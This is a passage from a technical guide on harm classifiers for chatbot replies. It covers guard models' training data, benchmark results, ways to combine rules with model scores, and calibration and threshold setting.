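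The training data came from public datasets, de-identified records of Salesforce employees using the software, synthetic examples and machine translations. Salesforce made some of the synthetic examples by altering harmless texts to make them unsafe. In-house annotators labelled part of the data by category, and a language model labelled more of it.

Salesforce reports an average F1 of 83.3 for SFR-Guard on public tests and 93 on its own private tests, compared with 78.7 and 84.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The larger lead on the private tests is expected, because SFR-Guard was trained on similar customer-service data. Salesforce also made unsafe examples for both training and the private tests by altering safe ones, so SFR-Guard may partly have learned to recognise the alterations. The public figure is probably the better guide for anyone outside Salesforce, but it covers a family of models from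 0.05 to 8 billion parameters, and a deployer may be using one of the weaker ones.

Salesforce's documentation does not make clear which model now serves the Trust Layer. One page names DistilBERT, the account of SFR-Guard says that "some" models in that family run in products including the Trust Layer, and the developer guide names no model. A deployer that generates long documents has reason to ask Salesforce which model is in use, because the DistilBERT model would have to score a long reply in pieces and Phi-3-mini would not.

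SFR-Guard's flags can also come with a written explanation. Salesforce gives a strong model, such as GPT-4o, the text and SFR-Guard's decision and asks it for the reasons. In Salesforce's user study, these explanations made decisions easier to check. But because a different model writes them after the decision, they give plausible reasons for the flag that may not be what caused it.

### Training data and labels at OpenAI

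Harmful texts are rare in OpenAI's traffic, so a random sample would have given annotators almost only harmless ones. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the examples that people label next. Each batch combined randomly selected texts, texts with high scores in some category, and texts with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

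The team tested active learning over three rounds. In each round, the classifier scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and the team picked about 2,000 for labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen through active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. For hateful content, active learning raised the share about 18-fold, to 3.09%. Classifiers trained on the texts chosen through active learning also improved more in every category than those trained on the random ones.

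Annotators and OpenAI's researchers met regularly to discuss borderline cases and rewrite the labelling instructions. To find mislabelled texts, the team split the training set in half, trained a model on each half and used it to score the other half. They flagged every text whose score disagreed with its label, then checked a sample of the flagged texts. If more than 30% of the sample were mislabelled, annotators relabelled all the flagged texts.

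An early version of the classifier rated the phrase "black women" as hateful with high confidence, so the team made synthetic examples from templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling in a group of people made the sentence hateful, while filling in an object such as a black blanket made it safe. A classifier can learn from such pairs that neither the insult nor the word "black" is enough by itself to make a sentence hateful. Adding 69,000 of these curated examples raised the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

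OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still cites that improvement, although it comes from an earlier model. Labelled texts from real traffic mattered more. When Markov and colleagues added 60,000 of them, the figure rose to 0.843. The synthetic examples seem to have hurt performance in one category, extremely graphic violence, where the AUPRC fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Performance also got worse when the team added a much larger volume of generated text with automatic labels. Synthetic data seems most useful for correcting a known mistake, with people checking the examples that are added.

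### OpenAI's published accuracy

For its current scorer, omni-moderation, OpenAI gives these AUPRC figures for text:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| sexual | 0.950 |
| violence | 0.875 |
| sexual/minors | 0.872 |
| self-harm | 0.841 |
| harassment | 0.832 |
| self-harm/intent | 0.826 |
| violence/graphic | 0.822 |
| hate | 0.790 |
| illicit | 0.747 |
| illicit/violent | 0.725 |
| hate/threatening | 0.711 |
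| self-harm/instructions | 0.673 |
| harassment/threatening | 0.637 |

AUPRC also depends on how rare each category is in the test set, so the ranking needs careful interpretation. Still, a deployer worried mainly about threats has less reason to trust the classifier than one worried about sexual content.

The figures are also old. OpenAI ran the evaluation for the model's release on 26 September 2024 and republished the results in June 2026, noting that they don't cover newer datasets or models. The test texts came from public data, so they may differ considerably from a 2026 chatbot's replies.

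OpenAI links to the public test set that Markov and colleagues released in 2022. Their classifier at the time scored 0.62 for harassment, 0.74 for violence and 0.80 for hate. If the texts are the same, the classifier became much better at detecting harassment and violence in two years but no better at detecting hate. The comparison is rough because OpenAI must have added labels or texts since 2022, when the categories didn't include illicit advice.

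### Training on severity

Classifiers that learn only "safe" and "unsafe" give a vague hint and a full set of instructions the same label. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025) defines severity scales for 11 topics, with level 0 for safe replies and levels 1 to 4 for harmful ones. The level depends on factors such as whether a reply discusses a harmful act or explains how to do it, and whether it targets one person or a whole group. For privacy invasion, a discussion is level 1, general instructions are level 2, detailed instructions are level 3, and instructions that someone could act on immediately are level 4.

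Chatbots normally refuse harmful requests, so harmful replies at a chosen severity level are hard to collect. The researchers had language models rewrite harmful replies to fit each level, and human annotators kept between 273 and 502 examples per level. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate generator for each level on part of that level's examples, and labeled each new reply with its generator's level. The training set has 54,897 examples, but only 2,600 of them are used to train the classifier to rate severity. The rest are used to train it to decide whether prompts and replies are safe or unsafe.

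The team also made the training replies harder to classify. They trained a first classifier, looked for harmful replies it had missed, and used these to replace easier ones. Two other guard models helped identify replies that were actually harmless.

The final model, BingoGuard-8B, detected 79.4% of harmful replies in the team's own test set, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o and 65.2% for WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI. BingoGuard-8B detected 19.3% of harmful replies at level 1 and 96.7% at level 4. The level 1 rate was low partly because the team chose to leave level 1 replies out of the safe-or-unsafe training. Including them lowered the results on other test sets, whose makers probably consider such replies safe. For naming the severity level, BingoGuard-8B reached an F1 of 78.4, while GPT-4o reached 54.3 with five examples in its prompt.

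The severity task in *BingoGuard* seems mainly to teach the model to grade severity, while the improvement in detecting harm seems to come from better training examples. When Yin and colleagues removed the severity task from the 8B model's training, its average F1 on public tests rose by 0.4 points and its detection rate on their own test set fell by 0.3 points. Omitting the harder replies lowered those scores by 2.0 and 3.3 points. Salesforce and the paper's summary both credit severity training with better detection of harm in general, but the experiment that isolates its effect doesn't support this.

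That ability is still worth having, because the probability of the word "unsafe" is a poor measure of severity. BingoGuard-8B and Meta's Llama Guard 3 both gave "unsafe" an average probability above 0.9 for harmful replies at every severity level. A deployer that sorted its review queue by this score would mix mild and severe cases together at the top.

### The reply, the prompt and flagged refusals

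A classifier that gets only the reply "Yes, twenty should be enough" can't tell whether it is a harmless answer about chairs or an alarming one about sleeping pills. Salesforce scans the prompt and the reply separately, and OpenAI also returns a set of scores for each. Qwen3Guard can take both together. It judges the prompt if it gets only a prompt, and the reply if it gets both.

The prompt alone is a poor predictor of whether the reply will be harmful. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 prompt-reply pairs from seven models. At least 93% of the replies to malicious prompts were safe, and only 8.5% of the prompts got a harmful reply from any model. Guards that the researchers trained on these exchanges reached an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of up to 0.885 when given the reply, and between 0.05 and 0.51 when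 given only the prompt.

Most safe replies to a malicious prompt are presumably refusals or warnings, and a classifier can flag these too. This invented reply, for example, shares much of its vocabulary with a threat: "I can't help you hurt your brother. If you think you might hit him, go to another room and call a friend." A classifier trained on few refusals may give it a high violence score. Because OpenAI's violence category covers mere depictions of violence, a flag on a refusal that describes an attack could be correct by that definition and still be useless to the deployer. The same flag would be an error under Salesforce's narrower definition.

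A classifier that sees the prompt as well as the reply can learn to judge the prompt instead of the reply. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, trained a classifier on 478,532 replies and tested it on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It classified only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to largely ignore the reply, so it flagged refusals along with harmful answers. The training data allowed this because all but 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe replies were harmful from the first token, so the classifier rarely had to wait for a reply to turn harmful.

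To correct this, Lenin and colleagues added 106,043 replies built around the guard's mistakes. About half of the new unsafe replies started harmlessly and became harmful later. They then averaged the weights of the original and retrained models. The average F1 on six public tests rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. Their labelling rule also covers half-refusals, so a reply that begins "I can't help with that" but then gives the procedure is labelled unsafe from the point where the procedure starts.

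HaloGuard produces a new score after every token of the reply, so an application can stop a harmful answer partway through. It flags the reply when one score reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70. OpenAI's scores arrive only once the full reply is ready, even if the user sees the text as the model writes it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, guards that had seen about a third of a reply reached 85–95% of their full-reply AUPRC, so waiting for the end may not be necessary.

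A deployer that counts flags to measure how often its chatbot produces harmful text should exclude flagged refusals first. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses harmful requests could appear more harmful than one that complies with them. WildGuard makes this easier by labeling separately whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful.

### Comparing guard models

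In 2026, Artificial Analysis partnered with NVIDIA to compare specialist guard models (several made by NVIDIA), OpenAI's omni-moderation and two general models. Each model classified the same 7,232 texts: 1,699 from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat (real messages to a chatbot, about 7% of them toxic) and 450 from XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. The headline figure is the unweighted average of the three F1 scores, so each XSTest question counts about eleven times as much as a ToxicChat message.

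Artificial Analysis found no single best guard. Some models caught more harm but also blocked more harmless text, while others did less of both, and it advises deployers to choose based on which error would be worse for them. The speed comparison slightly disadvantages OpenAI's omni-moderation, because Artificial Analysis reached it over the internet but ran the other models on its own servers.

All 7,232 texts were prompts, which is the bigger limitation for anyone choosing an output scorer. Artificial Analysis left the reply field empty even for models designed to score replies. Its ranking can help in choosing a filter for incoming messages, but a guard model that does well on prompts could still flag every refusal when scoring replies.

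Yin and colleagues did test replies, though with models from 2024 and early 2025. These are some of their F1 scores:

| Model | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | WildGuardTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 69.7 | 53.7 | 70.2 | 84.9 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 84.4 | 64.2 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| GPT-4o | 83.8 | 67.9 | 73.1 | 83.5 |
| BingoGuard-8B | 86.4 | 68.7 | 80.1 | 86.4 |

BingoGuard-8B did almost 18 points worse on SafeRLHF than on HarmBench, while its largest lead over GPT-4o on any one test set was 7 points. Every model in the table did worst on SafeRLHF. A vendor can therefore make a scorer look good or mediocre by choosing the test set.

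A guard model's size doesn't reliably predict its performance either. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested 14 guards on 79,331 samples, and a Qwen guard with 4 billion parameters had the highest recall, at 83.97%. It outscored larger guards, including a Llama Guard with 12 billion parameters and gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion. However, recall doesn't count false alarms, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

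## How rule and model results are combined into one score

A hybrid scorer combines a rule match and a model score for the same text into one result. A profanity list may flag the reply "Dick will call you back on Tuesday," while a good classifier should score it near 0. Depending on how the scorer combines these results, it could flag the reply, pass it or give it a score in between.

### Six designs

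| Design | What goes in | What comes out | Errors compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag if either part fires | A rule flag and a model flag | A flag | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
| Take the maximum | A rule score and a model score | A score | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
| Take a weighted average | A rule score and a model score | A score | Depends on the weights and threshold; often more misses |
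| Run rules first | The text, which goes to the model only if no rule matches | A flag, plus a model score for unmatched texts | Fewer misses, more false alarms |
| Let a rule override the model | A model score and a list of blocked or permitted phrases | The model's score, unless a rule replaces it | Blocking rules reduce misses and add false alarms; permitting rules do the reverse |
| Feed matches to the model | The text and a record of the matches | A score | Can reduce both errors, if the training data is good |

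If a rule match counts as a score of 1, then taking the maximum, running rules first and letting a blocking rule override the model all flag the same texts as a design that flags a text when either the rules or the model do. They differ in what a reviewer sees afterwards. Under the maximum, every matched text scores 1, so a mild swear word ranks above a threat that the model scored at 0.97. Giving mild words a lower rule score, such as 0.6, avoids this.

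Running rules first saves computing time because matched replies never reach the model, but the saving is usually small. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and the rules match 40% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 1.4% of replies then skip the model. Those replies also have no model score for a reviewer to check.

Rules that permit specific phrases can correct known false alarms. Salesforce gives "How do I force kill a computer program" as an example of a safe question that keyword filters may block. A deployer could add "force kill" to a list of permitted phrases, but if that phrase clears the whole text, it also clears a real threat two sentences later. It is safer to cancel only the match on "kill" in that phrase and still let the model score the text.

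Feeding matches to the model makes them evidence that other evidence can outweigh. The classifier already computes a logit from its summary of the text, and a match adds a learned amount to it:

logit = (logit from the text) + v × r

Here r is 1 if a rule matched and 0 if not, and v is learned in training. With v = 1.5, a match raises a text with a logit of −2 from a score of 0.12 to 0.38, and a text with a logit of 0 from 0.50 to 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the match would change the result only for the second text, which was already borderline. Learning a sensible v requires contrast cases, which are harmless texts that share words or form with harmful ones. A deployer can still add a word to the list overnight, but v reflects the old list until someone retrains the model, so this design gives up one of the main advantages of rules.

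### What the either-part design gains

Suppose the rules miss 60% of harmful texts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones, while the model misses 30% and wrongly flags 3%. The pair misses a text only if both parts miss it, and passes a harmless text only if both parts pass it. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one part makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely, the rates are:

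miss rate = 0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18

false-positive rate = 1 − (0.99 × 0.97) = 0.0397

So the miss rate falls from the model's 30% to 18%, and the false-positive rate rises from 3% to about 4%. In a sample of 10,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, the counts would be:

| Scorer | Harmful replies caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40 | 99 | 29% |
| Model alone | 70 | 297 | 19% |
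| Either part, independent errors | 82 | 393 | 17% |
| Either part, shared blind spots | 70 | 393 | 15% |

If the rules and the model make errors independently, adding the rules catches 12 more harmful replies but also raises 96 more false alarms, or eight for each extra catch. That ratio may be acceptable for threats but not for mild swearing.

The last row is the pessimistic case, in which every harmful reply that the model misses also gets past the rules. The miss rate stays at 30%, and the rules only add false alarms. Actual results probably fall between the last two rows, because rules and models tend to miss the same kinds of text. Word lists catch slurs easily, and classifiers usually do too, but both struggle with hateful sentences made of ordinary words. Twitch's AutoMod is a learned filter that relied heavily on slurs, so adding a list of slurs would presumably help it little.

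Deployers therefore have to measure the gain. They can collect labelled harmful texts that the model missed and count how many the rules catch. In this example, the rules would catch 40% if their misses were independent of the model's. If they catch only 10%, the rules and model together miss 27% of harmful texts. The sample needs to be fairly large, since 100 harmful texts would contain only about 30 that the model missed.

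Rules written specifically for the model's misses can also catch more of them than independence would imply, in principle all 30. New slang and insults peculiar to one industry are good candidates for such rules, while a general list of swear words mostly flags text the model already catches.

### What averaging can hide

A weighted average can pass a text even when one part is certain that it is harmful. *Toxicity*, the documentation of a small evaluation tool called ToxicityAgent, gives a full formula. The tool gives a word list 20% of the weight, a BERT-based toxicity model 40%, and a measure of similarity to harmful topics 40%. It then subtracts the result from 1 to get a safety score:

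safety = 1 − (0.2 × word list + 0.4 × model + 0.4 × similarity)

A text fails if its safety score is below 0.625, which means its weighted risk is above 0.375. A word-list match adds only 0.2 to the risk, so a reply with a listed slur, a model score of 0.3 and a similarity of 0.1 has a risk of 0.36 and passes. The reason given in the documentation for the low weight is that the word list covers little but is always reliable when it matches. If that were true, a match should be enough on its own to fail a text.

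The similarity measure has the same problem. According to the tool's documentation, only this measure can catch a request such as "walk me through synthesising nerve agents", which contains no profanity and gets a low toxicity score. If the toxicity model scored the request at 0.05, the similarity would have to exceed about 0.89 for the text to fail. The request is unlikely to be that similar to a short topic label such as "instructions for illegal activities", so it would probably pass. A rule that failed the text when either measure exceeded its own default threshold of 0.5 would be much more likely to catch it.

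Averaging across categories can cause even worse errors. *Azure Content Safety*, a page of Mozilla.ai's documentation, describes a program that calls Microsoft's scorer and combines severities for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. By default, it takes the highest of the four and fails any text at 2 or above. A deployer can choose the mean instead. At the same threshold, a text that is harmful in only one category then always passes, because even the maximum severity of 7 averages to 1.75 across the four, while a text with a mild 2 in every category fails.

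### How errors add up

Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but every extra category is another chance for a false alarm. If a scorer has six categories, each with an independent false-positive rate of 1%, the share of harmless texts that it flags in at least one category is:

1 − 0.99⁶ = 0.059, or 5.9%

The Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) tests language models with an any-category rule of this kind, counting a reply as unsafe if any of its Perspective scores exceeds 0.5 (QCRI, *Perspective API*).

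False positives also accumulate in long texts. If a scorer cuts a report into ten pieces and takes the highest score, a 1% false-positive rate for each piece becomes 9.6% for the report (1 − 0.99¹⁰). With six categories, the scorer makes 60 checks and would flag 45% of harmless reports.

These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors overlap. A sentence that wrongly sets off the hate category may well set off the identity category too, so the rate for six categories is between 1% and 6%. Errors also overlap across the pieces of one report because they share a subject. A harmless history of a war might raise false alarms in most of its pieces, and a sales report in none. Deployers should therefore measure false positives on complete texts of realistic length, because a vendor's figure for single sentences or categories can be far too low.

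Making each check stricter limits the overall false-alarm rate. For six independent categories to have a combined rate of 1%, each could wrongly flag only about 0.17% of harmless texts, and the higher thresholds needed would miss more harm. Averaging the scores of a text's pieces also reduces false alarms, but it can hide harm in a single piece. A report with one threatening piece scored at 0.95 and nine ordinary ones at 0.02 would average 0.11.

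Salesforce says that its older classifiers combined the scores of a text's pieces, but doesn't say how. To find out, a deployer could put one threatening paragraph into a long harmless report. A score about as high as the paragraph gets alone would suggest that the classifier takes the maximum of the scores, and a much lower score would suggest that it averages them. Microsoft accepts up to 10,000 characters per request and tells customers to split longer texts, so its deployers have to choose how to combine the scores.

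### What vendors disclose

Salesforce's hybrid scorer combines rules with a model (DistilBERT, or Flan-T5 in the 2023 account), but Salesforce does not give the formula that joins them. It says the two parts work together but does not say whether a rule match sets the profanity score to 1, raises it, or only affects the flag. Its developer guide also gives no method for deriving the flag from the category scores.

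A deployer can learn something about the formula by putting the same swear word into several very different sentences. If the profanity score is identical each time, a rule probably sets it, but if the score varies, the model must contribute. A score of 1 set by a rule would mean only that a listed word was present and would not measure how offensive the sentence was.

Microsoft discloses more about its classifiers than about how they work with lists. It describes its filter for hosted language models as an "ensemble of classification models". These models seem to have different jobs, since some grade the four harm categories and optional ones look for attacks on the model or copied text. In machine learning, "ensemble" often has a different meaning, which is several models whose answers to the same question are averaged. The deployer chooses which severity levels to block in each category,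 and a text that reaches a blocked level in any category triggers the filter.

Microsoft's separate moderation service adds a built-in blocklist for profanity and lets customers upload their own lists. Microsoft doesn't say in its overview how a match affects the severity scores. A match appears not to change them, because Mozilla.ai's program combines the severity scores and blocklist matches itself. It passes a text only if the severity is below the threshold and no blocklist entry matched. The program calculates its overall score from the severities alone, so a text can fail because of a listed word and still have a score of 0. A deployer that stores only the score would have no record of why the text failed.

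A combination rule also needs to handle a component that fails to run. If Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the language model's reply still arrives with the normal success code and an error message that the contents "are not filtered". An application that treats the missing result as a 0 would record an unchecked reply as safe.

Amazon Bedrock Guardrails has word filters, which match listed terms, and content filters, which are trained classifiers. Someone who uses the guardrails through another company's product may not learn which kind blocked a request. *Use Bedrock Guardrails with the /messages and /prompt endpoints*, from the business-software company Infor, lists five categories (hate, insults, sexual content, violence and misconduct). In its sample of a blocked request, however, the reply is "Blocked due to policy violation." and the list of warnings is empty. From that response,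 a deployer can't tell whether to correct the word list or the classifier.

### The overall score and its direction

An overall score of 1 means most toxic in Salesforce's training unit but safest in its 2023 article. Neither source gives a formula, though the 2023 article calls the score "an ensemble of all category scores". Some secondary accounts repeat the 2023 definition. One of them, Validity's *AI and the Einstein Trust Layer*, credits its diagram to the 2023 article, so it isn't independent evidence.

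The documentation for stored results doesn't make clear whether a higher score means safer or more toxic text. Salesforce's *Gen Ai Content Quality DMO* refers to a "safety/toxicity score", which could mean either. Salesforce's *Gen Ai Content Quality Category DMO* describes the stored category value only as a number. The developer guide lists no overall score among its main fields, and there is none in the complete response from July 2024 that Qodex's *Generate text (standalone prompt)* reproduces. The text in that response, a harmless explanation of web programming, scores 0.0001 for sexual content and 0 in the other five categories.

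Reversed scales are common enough that a deployer should check whether a higher score means safer or more toxic text. ToxicityAgent converts its risk score into a safety score so that higher is better on all of its tests. QCRI's final score is the share of replies that were safe, so it rises as the individual toxicity scores fall.

The formula matters as well as the direction. Suppose a reply scores 0.9 for profanity, 0.1 for hate and 0 in four other categories. Its overall score could be:

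| Formula | If 1 is most toxic | If 1 is safest |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The profane reply scores 0.83 on a safety scale, where higher means safer, but the same score on a toxicity scale would suggest high toxicity. The mean would make the reply look fairly safe whichever way the scale runs.

Salesforce's developer guide sends readers to a Salesforce Help page called "Review Toxicity Scores", which is the place to check the current definition. A test on the deployer's own system is still worthwhile, and takes a few minutes:

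1. Generate a plainly harmless reply, such as an explanation of how to reset a password, and a plainly profane one, for instance by asking the model to repeat a sentence with several strong swear words.
2. Check that the category scores and flags differ as expected. If the model refused to repeat the swearing, the test needs another example.
3. Compare the two overall scores. If the profane reply has the higher one, 1 means most toxic. If it has the lower one, 1 means safest.
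4. Repeat the comparison wherever the score appears, including stored records and dashboards, because a report may reverse the scale or fill in a missing score with 0.

Both replies are needed because a single score of 0 could mean perfectly harmless, extremely toxic or never scored. Comparing several replies with different category scores can also show how the overall score is calculated. If it always equals the highest category score, or 1 minus that score, the scorer is probably taking the maximum.

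## How scores are calibrated and thresholds are set

A scorer is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are harmful. The sigmoid function turns any logit into a score between 0 and 1, but it doesn't guarantee calibration. Training tends to make a classifier overconfident. Even after the classifier labels its training examples correctly, training can still reduce the loss by moving the logits further from zero, which pushes the scores towards 0 and 1. The scores are just as extreme on new texts, where the classifier makes more mistakes.

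Calibration is separate from ranking. A scorer that gave every harmful text 0.3 and every harmless one 0.2 would rank texts perfectly, but its scores would be wrong as probabilities, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag nothing. If one text in 1,000 is harmful, a scorer that gave every text 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish harmful texts from harmless ones.

### Expected calibration error

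The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It uses the model's confidence in its own verdict, so a harm score of 0.9 counts as 90% confidence in "unsafe" and a harm score of 0.1 as 90% confidence in "safe". Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of verdicts that were correct:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

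Here n_b is the number of texts in bin b, and N is the total. Studies often use 10 or 15 bins, but three are enough for an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| Confidence | Texts | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 700 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.070 |

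The ECE is 0.105, or 10.5%. This model is overconfident, since it is right less often than its confidence implies in every bin.

A scorer with a low expected calibration error (ECE) can still be bad at finding harm. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose language models as moderators on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, at 12.7%, but missed 54% of the harmful texts. Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 3% on harmful texts and 73% on harmless ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. A deployer should ask for separate ECE figures for harmful and harmless texts.

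### Measurements on guard models

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured the expected calibration error (ECE) of nine open guard models on twelve public datasets. The lowest average was 14.4% for prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4% for replies, from MD-Judge. Six of the nine models were overconfident. Error also varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

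Accuracy changed with the model that wrote the reply. In a test on replies to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 60.0 on replies from Llama 2 and 91.2 on replies from Starling. WildGuard's calibration error ranged from 9.2% to 37.3% depending on the model. Each model supplied only 33 to 69 replies, so some of this variation is probably chance, and F1 also depends on how many of the replies were harmful. Still, a deployer that switches its chatbot to a different language model has reason to recheck its scorer.

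These guards date from 2023 and 2024, but newer ones are not clearly better calibrated. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, compared 13 guards on seven datasets. These are five of the results:

| Guard | Average ECE | Lowest and highest ECE on one dataset |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 1.9% and 16.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 2.5% and 26.6% |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 2.1% and 23.8% |
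| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 3.4% and 27.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 3.2% and 26.9% |

LLaDA-Guard is the team's own model. Llama Guard 4 did worse than its predecessor. Qwen3Guard 8B ranked texts best of the 13 but was one of the worse calibrated. Measured calibration also depends on the set-up. On OpenAI's public test set, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 20.6% for WildGuard, while Liu and colleagues had found 33.8%.

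Even models sold on the quality of their probabilities can be much worse calibrated on one dataset than on another. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, tested several models designed to return a probability instead of text. One of them, Jev, had an ECE of 3.4% on one moderation dataset and 18.3% on another. OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna had 10.3% and 29.7% on the same two datasets. A vendor's claim that its scores are calibrated is therefore weak evidence that they will be calibrated on a deployer's own texts.

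### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence by dividing every logit by one number, the temperature T:

1. Collect labelled texts that the scorer was not trained on.
2. Record the scorer's logit for each text.
3. Try different values of T, and keep the one that gives the lowest average cross-entropy loss on the labels.
4. Divide the logit of every new text by T before applying the sigmoid.

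With T = 2, a logit of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95, and a logit of −2 gives 0.27 instead of 0.12. The order of the texts and the flags at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same, but flags at other thresholds can change. At 0.9, for example, the first text would no longer be flagged, so a deployer that rescales its scores also has to reset its thresholds.

The gains depend on how closely the labelled texts resemble the ones to be scored. Liu and colleagues fitted T on the 450 prompts of XSTest and applied it to every other dataset. The average error on replies fell for eight of the nine guards, but only by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting T on just 100 examples from the same source as the texts being scored worked better. On replies from the WildGuard dataset, this cut Llama Guard 3's error from 11.1% to 8.6%, while the temperature fitted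 on XSTest raised it to 13.0%.

Hu found much larger gains by fitting the temperature T on half of the benchmark texts and testing on the other half. The ECE of the six general-purpose models fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so all six models had been very overconfident.

Temperature scaling can't correct a scorer that flags too much, because it never moves a score across 0.5. Adding a second fitted number to the logit can correct this, but needs more labelled data. A deployer that gets only a score p from a hosted service can recover a logit with ln(p / (1 − p)) and use it to fit both the temperature and the added number. This doesn't work for scores of exactly 0 or 1, which a rule layer may produce.

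Those with access to the model can also retrain it to improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a training method that reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35–40%, though the error for Llama Guard 3 8B on one dataset of replies was still 23–25% after this training.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a guard model's general tendency to favour one answer, and it needs no labelled texts. The deployer measures this tendency by running the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space. Llama Guard 3 gives a blank prompt a 90.5% probability of being safe.

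The deployer then divides each probability for a real text by the matching probability for the blank one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the guard gives a prompt a probability of 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.70 for "safe":

unsafe: 0.30 / 0.095 = 3.16

safe: 0.70 / 0.905 = 0.77

corrected score = 3.16 / (3.16 + 0.77) = 0.80

The correction changed a prompt's verdict from unflagged to flagged. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can change verdicts at a threshold of 0.5, so it can also introduce errors. It requires the guard's probabilities, which *UniGuard* (2026) also uses to check whether a guard is biased by default toward "safe" or "unsafe".

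In tests by Liu and colleagues, contextual calibration reduced average error for five of six guards on prompts but only two of nine on replies. MD-Judge's error on replies rose from 11.4% to 33.3%. One likely reason is that a blank reply poorly represents several sentences of prompt and reply. Temperature scaling with a small labelled sample is the better choice for scoring a chatbot's output.

### OpenAI's calibrated scores

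OpenAI announced its current scorer in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024). It described the scores as calibrated, said they "more accurately represent the probability" of a policy violation, and promised that they would be much more consistent across future models. In its current guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model, so custom policies based on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

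Two versions of a classifier can both be well calibrated and still disagree about a particular text. An older model might give an ambiguous threat a score of 0.6, while a newer one that makes better use of the context gives it 0.3. A deployer with a threshold of 0.5 would then stop flagging the text. Deployers that set their own thresholds therefore need to recheck them when the model changes.

The announcement gives no calibration error, so a deployer can't tell how close the scores are to true probabilities. The scores are also based on OpenAI's broad definitions, so a violence score of 0.8 could be well calibrated even for a hospital chatbot's harmless replies about injuries.

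### Why most flags can be wrong when harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful, and its scorer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The scorer flags 90 harmful replies and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%. In general:

precision = (recall × h) / (recall × h + false-positive rate × (1 − h))

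where h is the share of texts that are harmful. The same scorer gives very different results as h changes:

| Share of texts that are harmful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

In many test sets, about half the texts are harmful, so a scorer can look nearly perfect in a test and produce mostly false alarms in use. For precision to reach 50% in the example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% with no loss of recall.

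Even recent classifiers can produce mostly false flags when harmful replies are rare. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that caught 93.2% of harmful replies when limited to flagging at most 5% of safe ones. The next best open model tested caught 65.7%. But if one reply in 1,000 were harmful, a 5% false-positive rate would mean about 55 flags for every harmful reply caught.

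The rarity of harmful text also changes what a score means. If a scorer is perfectly calibrated on a test set that is half harmful, there are four harmful texts for every harmless one among those scored 0.8. If real traffic contains the same kinds of text but 999 harmless ones for every harmful one, the ratio at that score becomes 4 to 999. A score of 0.8 then means a 0.4% chance of harm, and a text would need a score of 0.999 to have an even chance of being harmful. A deployer therefore has to calibrate scores on texts with a realistic share of harm, or correct for the difference.

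### Deriving a threshold from costs

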